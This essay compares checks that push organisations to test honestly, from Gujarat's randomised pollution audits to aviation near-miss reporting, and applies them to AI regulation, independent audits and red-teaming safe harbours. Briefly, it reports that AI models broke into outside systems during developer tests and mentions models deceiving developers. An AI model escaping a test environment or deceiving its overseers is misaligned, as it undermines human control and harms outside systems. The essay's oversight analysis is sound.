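The public record lacks evidence of motive. No document from an AI developer has yet emerged that resembles the Merck email about designing a trial so that a difference "would not be evident". Fear of bad results could explain the late cards, short tests and cautious wording, but so could the rush to launch that most developers are in. Merck's emails became public through litigation over Vioxx, and the lawsuits that OpenAI now faces over ChatGPT may similarly show outsiders how an AI company chooses its tests.

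## Which checks work when an organisation would rather not look?

An AI evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test its next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently. Auditors have had the same problem for much longer, because the firm they examine usually hires and pays them. A regulator can change who pays the tester, who chooses the test, who learns the result, or the consequences of a bad result.

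Several cases have already shown that it helps to let an outsider choose the test. The outcomes trials that the FDA required for diabetes drugs revealed a rise in heart failure, IIHS found SUVs with weak passenger sides, and DOT&E can hold up a weapon's field tests until it approves the plan. But an outsider's choice of test achieves little if the organisation can then pick a lenient tester.

### Who pays the auditor?

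In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered yearly audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired an auditor, who had to visit three times a year, sample its smoke and waste water, and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban them for false reports.

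By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although proper sampling at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably inventing readings. A plant that buys a report with invented readings avoids a test but still has figures to show the regulator.

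Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system and randomly assigned an auditor to each. The auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

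| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but re-checks found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest auditors.

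The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings varied between plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and capping their readings reduces the fall to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because most of the improvement came from plants far above it. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for those plants, so they had the most to fear. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

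The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without random assignment, for instance, an auditor who expects re-checks still gains from a reputation for leniency.

In 2015, Gujarat began using software across the state to assign auditors to plants at random, so that neither the plant nor the regulator chooses who audits whom (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*). India's national rules of 2025 follow this only in part. They provide for random selection of auditors (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*), but companies may also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and the rules leave payment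 to later guidelines (Mongabay India, *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025). Nearly half the posts at the state pollution boards were vacant in 2025, so an honest report of a violation may not lead to a penalty.

The Gujarat system also depended on measurements that a second team could repeat within days. A regulator could copy it fairly easily for crash tests or emissions tests. A second team could re-examine the data from a five-year drug trial but could not cheaply repeat the trial.

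### Lighter penalties for companies that look

An auditor who checks a fixed list of pollutants will miss a problem that isn't on the list. The company might find it, but in the early 1990s American companies complained that looking for problems got them fined. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, cite the brewer Coors, one of several firms that discovered illegal emissions from practices they had thought harmless, told the regulators, and faced large fines.

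The EPA's 1995 Audit Policy waives the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation if the company found it through systematic checks, reported it within 21 days and corrected it, usually within 60 days. The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. If $20,000 of a $100,000 fine represents those savings, the company pays at most $20,000. A rule like this, which protects people from penalties for testing or reporting in good faith, is called a safe harbour.

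Roughly 28,000 facilities reported their own violations under the EPA's audit policy between 1995 and 2020, according to Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. Most of the early reports concerned minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations that companies reported in the policy's first years with those the EPA found by its usual methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations and 17% of those the EPA found. GTE, a telephone company, accounted for 511 violations by not telling the authorities about batteries that contained sulphuric acid. Fines before any reduction were also smaller for self-reported violations.

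This is partly because the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. The requirement to fix the problem may matter just as much. The firm in the worked example avoided a free test because finding a defect would have led it to spend 60 on a repair. If a safe harbour cancelled the fine but still required the repair, the firm would still have to pay the 60, so it still wouldn't test. A missing form, by contrast, costs almost nothing to correct.

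Critics of such policies also worry that companies can report small violations to keep inspectors away from larger problems. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007), a study of Clean Air Act enforcement, did find that facilities faced fewer inspections after reporting a violation, although the EPA had never promised this. But the facilities' compliance records also improved.

Fewer inspections also mean fewer chances to record a violation, so a cleaner record isn't conclusive. A later version of Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* also found fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, which is better evidence. But it found these benefits only at facilities with good past records. Inspectors had eased off only at those facilities, as a regulator would want.

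Hazardous waste inspectors seem to have been less discerning. *The consequences of environmental self-policing* (2007) found that facilities with poor records got a larger reduction in inspections than those with good records. It also found that facilities were more likely to report violations if inspectors visited often. A safe harbour therefore works best alongside a real chance of getting caught. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000) reached a similar conclusion from a theoretical model, in which the agency saves money on inspections but must still carry out some.

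### Keeping the audit secret

Many American states went further than the EPA. Audit privilege keeps a company's environmental audit documents out of court, usually on condition that the company corrects what it finds. Immunity laws cancel the penalty for violations that a company reports. Texas offers both, as TCEQ's *A Guide to the Texas Environmental, Health, and Safety Audit Privilege Act* (2013) explains. The EPA objected to this "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that adopted it.

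Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, compared toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states between 1989 and 2003. Laws making self-audits privileged were associated with emissions about 16% lower in one model and 8% lower in another. Laws granting complete immunity were associated with emissions about 12% and 4.5% higher. They argue that both kinds of law encourage companies to look for violations, but complete immunity also removes much of the reason to prevent them.

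These estimates are not fully separate, because 20 of the 22 states with immunity laws also had privilege, and only four states had privilege alone. For a state with both, the combined effect is a fall of about 4% in either model. The emissions data also came from the companies' own reports, so if immunity led companies to measure more carefully, some of the apparent increase could be pollution they had not previously recorded.

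Even so, the study gives some support to Taylor's argument that companies would test more if plaintiffs could not use the results. It provides less evidence about how much this would harm victims, because a regulator can measure a factory's emissions without seeing its audit, but an injured person may need the company's own test records, as in the Pinto case.

### Why aviation protects reports of near-misses

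In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The FAA set up a confidential reporting programme the next year and soon handed the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. A pilot who broke a rule by accident and files a report within ten days can normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA can still record the violation.

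The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. A crash leaves wreckage and recordings, so investigators can learn a great deal without offering anyone immunity. A near-miss may leave no evidence except the memory of the people involved, who will keep quiet if they could lose their licences by speaking. Protecting deliberate violations would give people less reason to obey the rules, as complete immunity may have done for polluters.

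A near-miss is useful partly because it can reveal a weakness, as an adversarial test would, without a manager having to approve it. The crew can then report it without asking the airline's permission. But the reports are voluntary, so they can't show how often a problem occurs, and strong evidence that the reporting programme prevents accidents is hard to find. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 GAO finding that the FAA and NASA had no formal national evaluation of the programme's effectiveness.

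The model also works poorly for a product that has not yet failed. A confidential report from the van company's engineer would record the suspicion about the seat anchor outside the company, but somebody would still have to crash-test the van to check it.

### Paying employees to speak

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects from cases with penalties above $1 million. It has paid out more than $2 billion since Congress created the programme in 2010. Congress later introduced similar rewards for people who report car safety problems. In 2021 NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that Hyundai and Kia were not dealing properly with faulty engines.

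Rewards seem to make people more likely to report fraud. In an earlier study of corporate frauds, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where people who report fraud against government programmes can claim a share of the money recovered, compared with 14% in other industries. Other differences between health care and those industries may explain part of the gap, but it is large.

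Whistleblowers mostly expose concealment and falsification, as at Daihatsu, where a whistleblower revealed rigged collision tests. Whistleblower reward programmes pay out only when the government collects a penalty, and declining an optional test usually breaks no law. An engineer could therefore claim a reward for reporting a refusal to test only if the company had a legal duty to test.

Rewards for reporting bad findings may discourage testing. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that companies may audit themselves less because a disgruntled employee could report a bad finding. In the worked example, a free test was worth about −1 to the firm when its report had a one in five chance of surfacing in a lawsuit. If rewards raised that chance to one in two, the test would be worth −2.7.

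Whistleblowing can also encourage testing, because an employee can report both a dangerous product that the company never tested and the memo rejecting the test. If this raised the firm's chance of having to pay for untested harm from 0.3 to 0.5, testing would become the better choice. Nobody appears to have measured whether this effect is larger than the opposite one. Rewarding employees for reporting ignored warnings, as well as bad results, would reduce the advantage of having no results.

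### When rivals do the testing

Competitors have the equipment, the expertise and a reason to find fault. In the early 2000s, Dutch authorities, reportedly acting on a competitor's tip, stopped sales of Sony's PlayStation because a cable contained cadmium, a toxic metal restricted in the European Union. Sony missed $110 million in revenue. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, use the case to introduce a model of firms that test one another's products.

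Rivals can often find violations more cheaply than a regulator can. A single computer contains about 3,000 materials, and checking each for six restricted substances could cost a regulator up to $200,000. A rival that knows the supply chain can guess which parts to check. Once the rival names the part, the regulator can confirm the violation at little cost. Rivals can also find faults that the official test does not cover. Whirlpool showed that some LG refrigerators used too much energy in conditions outside the standard procedure, and the US Department of Energy stopped LG from selling them under the Energy Star label.

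In the model, each firm decides how hard to work at meeting a standard and how much to spend on testing its rivals. Evidence of a violation gets the rival's product blocked, which raises the price the others can charge. Too many competitors weaken this incentive because they share the gain. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and has a 5% chance of finding a violation, which would earn the other firms $10 million in total. A single rival would expect to gain $500,000 and would run the test, but four equal rivals would each expect $125,000, less than the test costs, so none would run it. Plambeck and Taylor find that the chance of catching a violation first rises with the number of competitors and then falls.

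They also find that testing by the regulator can drive out testing by rivals. A rival has less reason to pay for a test if the regulator is likely to find the fault anyway. A little official testing therefore leaves the chance of detection unchanged, because rivals test less. A lot of official testing stops rivals from testing at all and can even make firms comply less. This result is theoretical and matters only where rivals would otherwise test.

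In some markets, rivals would not test each other's products. A maker of cheap, low-quality goods takes so few sales from its rivals that they don't bother to test its products, so in the model it ignores the standard. Testing by rivals also works badly when a violation harms the public rather than the buyer, because buyers will not pay more for a product that complies.

A rival with the same weakness has another reason to keep quiet. *Rivalry information acquisition and disclosure* finds that whether firms expose a competitor's poor quality depends on how the news would affect their own sales, and that official testing may be more useful where they would stay silent. Both reasons for silence applied to diesel cars in Europe, since the fumes harmed the public and several of Volkswagen's rivals also had weak emission controls.

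### What outsiders need before they can test

Insurers have a direct interest in finding danger because they pay for the damage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, can crash-test cars without carmakers' permission because it can buy them. Other insurers write the right to inspect into their contracts. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, built its business on inspecting the boilers it insured, and a factory that refused an inspection could lose its cover.

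Insurers have little reason to investigate harms they don't expect to pay claims for. If nobody can trace a cancer to a solvent, the insurer covering the solvent gains little by studying the solvent's effects. An insurer may also find it cheaper to raise the premium than to investigate.

Journalists usually expose results that already exist, as the BBC did with the British cladding test, but some publications run their own tests. The American magazine *Consumer Reports* buys products anonymously from ordinary shops. In 1988 it reported that the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, tipped up too easily in sharp turns. The Samurai had stayed upright on the magazine's usual course before the testers altered it. Suzuki sued in 1996, alleging that the magazine had rigged the test, and the two sides settled in 2004 without payment.

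Adversarial testers are supposed to change the conditions until something goes wrong, but the dispute shows that a manufacturer can present this to a jury as cheating. Testers could reduce this risk by publishing their method in advance, though that would also let the manufacturer prepare for the test.

Security researchers, who look for flaws in software, may break the law by examining a product they own. American copyright law forbids bypassing the digital locks on software, including software in cars. In July 2015 the EPA opposed an exemption for car software because it feared owners would tamper with emission controls. Two months later it accused Volkswagen of hiding illegal software behind those locks. The government approved an exemption for good-faith security research that October. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring anti-hacking charges over such research,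 but a company can still sue a researcher for breaking the terms of a licence.

### How the checks compare

Of the checks in the table, only the Gujarat reform was tested in a randomised experiment. The evidence for the others comes from statistical comparisons, theory or individual cases.

| Check | What it changes | Form of avoidance it addresses | Best evidence | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
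| Tests required by a regulator | Who chooses the test | Not running the test | Diabetes outcomes trials found unexpected harms | The regulator does not know which test to require |
| New tests designed by outsiders | Who chooses the test | Testing under easy conditions | IIHS's small-overlap crash tests | Makers improve only what the new test measures |
| Independent testing office | Who chooses the test and who learns the result | Weak or late tests | DOT&E's reports on weapons | Leaders cut its staff or hide its reports |
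| Assigned auditors, pooled pay and re-checks | Who pays the tester | Buying a lenient or invented result | The experiment by Duflo and colleagues | The regulator does not act on honest reports |
| Lower fines for self-reported violations | What a bad result costs | Not auditing for fear of fines | Toffel and Short's studies of air pollution | Companies report mainly minor violations |
| Audit privilege | Who learns the result | Not auditing for fear of lawsuits | Guerrero and Innes's comparison of states | Victims lose evidence |
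| Confidential near-miss reports | What reporting costs the individual | Leaving incidents unrecorded | Long use in aviation, with no formal evaluation by 2004 | Nobody is obliged to follow up with a test |
| Whistleblower rewards | Who learns the result | Mainly concealment, and avoidance where there is a duty to test | More employee reports of fraud in health care | Fear of leaks discourages testing |
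| Testing by rivals | Who chooses and pays for the test | Gaps in official testing | The PlayStation and LG cases | Rivals share the weakness or leave the cost to others |
| Testing by insurers, journalists and researchers | Who chooses and pays for the test | Forbidding or discouraging outside tests | IIHS's crash tests | Lawsuits, licence terms and lack of access |

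## Which rules now make AI developers look?

The new AI laws mostly let developers choose both the tests and the testers, whereas several of the stronger checks give at least one of those choices to someone else. Of the American and European laws aimed at the most capable models, only the European Union's AI Act requires developers to test them. California makes developers publish a safety plan and follow it, and a similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US government asks for early access to new models under an officially voluntary framework.

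| Rule | In force | Must the developer test? | Must an outsider test? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Yes, to the state of the art | No, but the European Commission can test the model itself | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, since 2025 | Yes, with strong elicitation | Usually | None of its own |
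| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Only as its own plan provides | No, but it must disclose how far outsiders were involved | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Only as its own plan provides | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal framework | Since June 2026 | No | The government can ask for access before release | None, though the government has used export controls |

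### Europe's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to carry out and document adversarial tests. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A developer can do all of this testing itself. According to *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, the testing may be internal or independent, as appropriate, and should happen particularly before the first release.

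The duty covers how well a developer tests, as well as whether it tests at all. A developer that gave its model one try at each hacking task, when every competent tester allowed ten, could break the law even if it reported the score accurately. But a small group of developers and evaluators largely decides what counts as state of the art. If none of them has a test hard enough to find the limits of a model's research ability, no developer breaks the law by lacking one.

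A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, while Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must show some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Signatories promise to draw out a model's abilities thoroughly enough that their tests don't understate what it can do. They also promise to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or they search early and find nobody qualified. Few such evaluators exist, so a developer could often truthfully claim the second exception.

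Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the largest fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion would save €20 million by skipping a test that the Act requires. Its maximum fine would be €300 million. If the Commission set every fine at the maximum, skipping the test would save money on average only if the chance of a fine was below 1 in 15. If the usual fine were €30 million, that threshold would rise to 2 in 3. The Commission can fine a developer for negligence as well as for intent, so ignorance is a poor defence.

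### When the Commission does the testing

The Commission can also test a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, if a developer's documents don't settle whether it has complied or if a systemic risk needs investigating. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the testers' work, so that the developer can't easily learn the questions and prepare its next model for them, the way carmakers could prepare for a published crash test.

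These powers address the main fault in Gujarat's old pollution audits, because the developer doesn't choose the tester. The developer may object to an expert, but the Commission decides. The Commission must consider, among other things, whether the expert has had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. Most experienced evaluators probably have, so a strict reading would leave few candidates. The Commission's own evaluation unit is small too, with 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

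A developer that submits thin evidence therefore risks a test it cannot control. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep an AI model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be an infringement. This is close to the arrangement that worked in Figueroa and colleagues' model, where a firm investigated only if it would probably face a ban without evidence. How much these powers change a developer's behaviour depends on whether it expects the Commission to use them.

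The only enforcement reported so far has been requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent the first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

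OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests after their models broke into outside systems during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

The Act may not cover those incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exempts the developers' tests. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase more naturally describes planned trials than an accidental escape.

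If the lawyers are right, a developer must test a model before releasing it but faces no penalty under the Act if the test itself does harm. The lack of a penalty has one advantage, because developers might run fewer realistic hacking tests if they were penalised for accidents. But it also leaves a company like Hugging Face without the Act's protection. A developer that kept a dangerous model for internal use might not have to test it at all.

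### California's law enforces the developer's own promises

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

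The plan must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, checks whether a model has reached them, and uses outside assessors. The law doesn't specify a test, a standard for drawing out a model's abilities, or a minimum role for outside assessors. Earlier proposals in California would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, then convened the expert group whose recommendations shaped SB 53.

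A developer can thus break the law by skipping a test that its plan promised, but not by promising fewer tests. If the plan promises the same $20 million test and the developer skips it, the developer risks a fine of at most $1 million for that violation, so even a certain fine would cost less than the test. The developer could also remove the promise, provided it published the new plan and a justification within 30 days. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure to negligence claims, which would give such a developer some reason to promise more.

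The publication rules do more than the fines to make developers look. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement by the time it releases a new model. A safety report published six weeks late, like the one for Grok 4, would now be a violation. However, the law doesn't count giving outsiders a model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it as a release, and a developer might try to evade the rule by arguing that this exception covers an experimental version.

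SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only internally, which the EU's testing duty may not cover. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't see these summaries, and they cover only what the developer has assessed.

Parts of the law make it riskier for developers to know about a danger than not to know. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law excuses a statement made in good faith that was "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that never ran a test may sincerely believe the risk is low, which it couldn't honestly say after an alarming result. The reasonableness requirement limits this advantage, since a court could find it unreasonable to reassure the public without testing.

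Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, so the 15 days never start for a developer that doesn't search its records. GM's five-day deadline for reporting defects had the same weakness. The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases the danger. Most of the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026 probably fall outside it.

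New York's RAISE Act will add little to this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the final version, from March 2026, cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Large developers will have to publish a plan and follow it.

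The main difference may come from later rules. New York gave its financial regulator broad power to write them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator could use that power to ask for more detail about how developers test, but it would have to stay within a law based on the developers' own plans.

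### Early access for the US government

In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

A second executive order, in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and didn't let them return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model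 Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The argument's main point is persuasive, because a developer that has watched the government take a rival's products off the market will not treat a request for access as optional. But a normal licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell which tests the government runs or what counts as failing.

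Secrecy also makes the effect on developers' own testing hard to predict. If the government tests thoroughly, a developer has good reason to find a dangerous ability before officials do. But if officials rely mostly on what the developer tells them, a worrying result could delay the launch, and the developer would be better off not having that result. A published standard that required evidence of safety would remove some of the temptation to avoid testing, because a developer with no results would fail.

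### Proposals for independent audits

No American or European law yet requires AI developers to have their overall safety practices audited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how such audits could work. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. They would look at misuse, unintended model behaviour, the security of data and weights, and social harms such as encouraging self-harm.

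The proposal has four levels of assurance, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on what the company provides | Recommended now for all leading developers |
| 2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
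| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The higher the level, the more confidential material auditors would see, potentially including training methods, the use of computing power and records of how managers made decisions. They would also interview staff and choose their own measures of safety instead of only confirming the company's.

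An evaluator who receives a finished model can learn what it does, but not which proposed tests a manager refused. An auditor who reads the records and interviews the staff could find the request, the refusal and the reason. In the delivery-van example, the auditor would see the engineer's note about the seat anchor. But managers who expect an auditor to read such notes may stop writing them, much as lawyers stopped asking for written reports after the Capital One ruling, so an auditor would have to treat a missing record as suspicious.

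Brundage and colleagues leave open who should pay for audits, but they want researchers to look urgently for alternatives to payment by the audited company. In the meantime, they propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A new body, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

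These safeguards are weaker than those in Gujarat, which assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and re-checked their work. A regulator could create a similar pool by charging each developer a fee. Random assignment would achieve less with only a few qualified auditors to choose from, and repeating a long study of an entire company would be expensive.

The larger weakness is that a company could refuse to be audited. The proposal relies on insurers, investors and government buyers to make audits attractive. A developer that expects a good result would gain from hiring an auditor, but one that fears a bad result could object on grounds of cost or secrecy, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the objection was sincere.

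### Objections to audits

Audits would be slow. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, mainly to learn how much AI was speeding up the company's research. An audit of the whole company would cover much more, and the developer might release another model before the auditors finished. For the largest developers, this delay would probably matter more than the fee. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodically examining things that change slowly, such as management, automatically checking those that change quickly, and letting an audit's conclusions lapse when the system changes.

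Developers also have good reasons to protect what auditors would see. A rival could use details of their training methods, and a thief who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions, and AI auditors could inspect the most sensitive files on the company's premises. The public would still see only a redacted report, as happened with METR's. Giving a regulator the full version would help, because the company would know that somebody with power over it had read the evidence.

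Few people can audit AI developers, and many of them already work for one. Requiring former employees to wait a long time before auditing the industry would make auditors more independent but even scarcer. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that might carry out such audits. They know the work well but may be more optimistic about it than outsiders.

Auditors with few clients are more likely to be captured by them. An auditor with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income by offending one, whereas a large accounting firm can lose a client with little effect on its income. A legal right of access like the Commission's would let evaluators see a developer's next model without the developer's goodwill, even if they still depended on developers for payment.

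### Testing without the developer's permission

Researchers can test a public model without being invited, but they may break the developer's terms of service. OpenAI's terms, for example, have forbidden users to bypass its safety measures, which is what researchers try to do when they look for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The company can suspend their accounts, and they may also fear a lawsuit.

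*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people who test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. It also proposes protecting these testers from account suspensions, since a ban can end a project as effectively as a lawsuit. Developers could let an independent body decide who qualifies, which would stop a company from admitting only friendly researchers. OpenAI widened its existing protection for security researchers after seeing a draft of the paper.

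The EU code of practice includes a similar promise. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models and not to retaliate against them over the results. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The developer still decides who gets this access but must publish its criteria. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers to protect auditors and researchers too, but only if they follow good practice, so that the protection doesn't excuse reckless testing.

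A safe harbour for outside researchers makes weak internal testing riskier for a developer, because they may soon find what its own staff missed. However, outsiders usually get a model only after release and with its safeguards on, so they can show that a safeguard fails but can't easily show how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. They can study a model with downloadable weights much more thoroughly, because they can remove its safeguards themselves and run it without an account.

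### Protection for employees

Employees know about missing tests before outsiders do. SB 53 forbids developers to punish safety staff who report a violation of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Staff can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update anyone who uses it each month on the investigation, and normally show the reports to directors every quarter.

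If a worker shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. The law offers no reward for reporting, and its special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report violations.

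An engineer who wants to report a developer for refusing to run a test has a strong case if the developer promised that test in its plan, because the refusal is then a violation. Otherwise, the engineer needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, and the refused test might have been the best way to show that. A vaguer plan therefore makes it harder for staff to report such refusals.

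Staff have broader grounds for reporting in Europe, where inadequate testing can itself break the law. Since August 2026, EU rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Employees can report a missing test to the AI Office, which has opened a channel for such reports and has the power to run the test itself.
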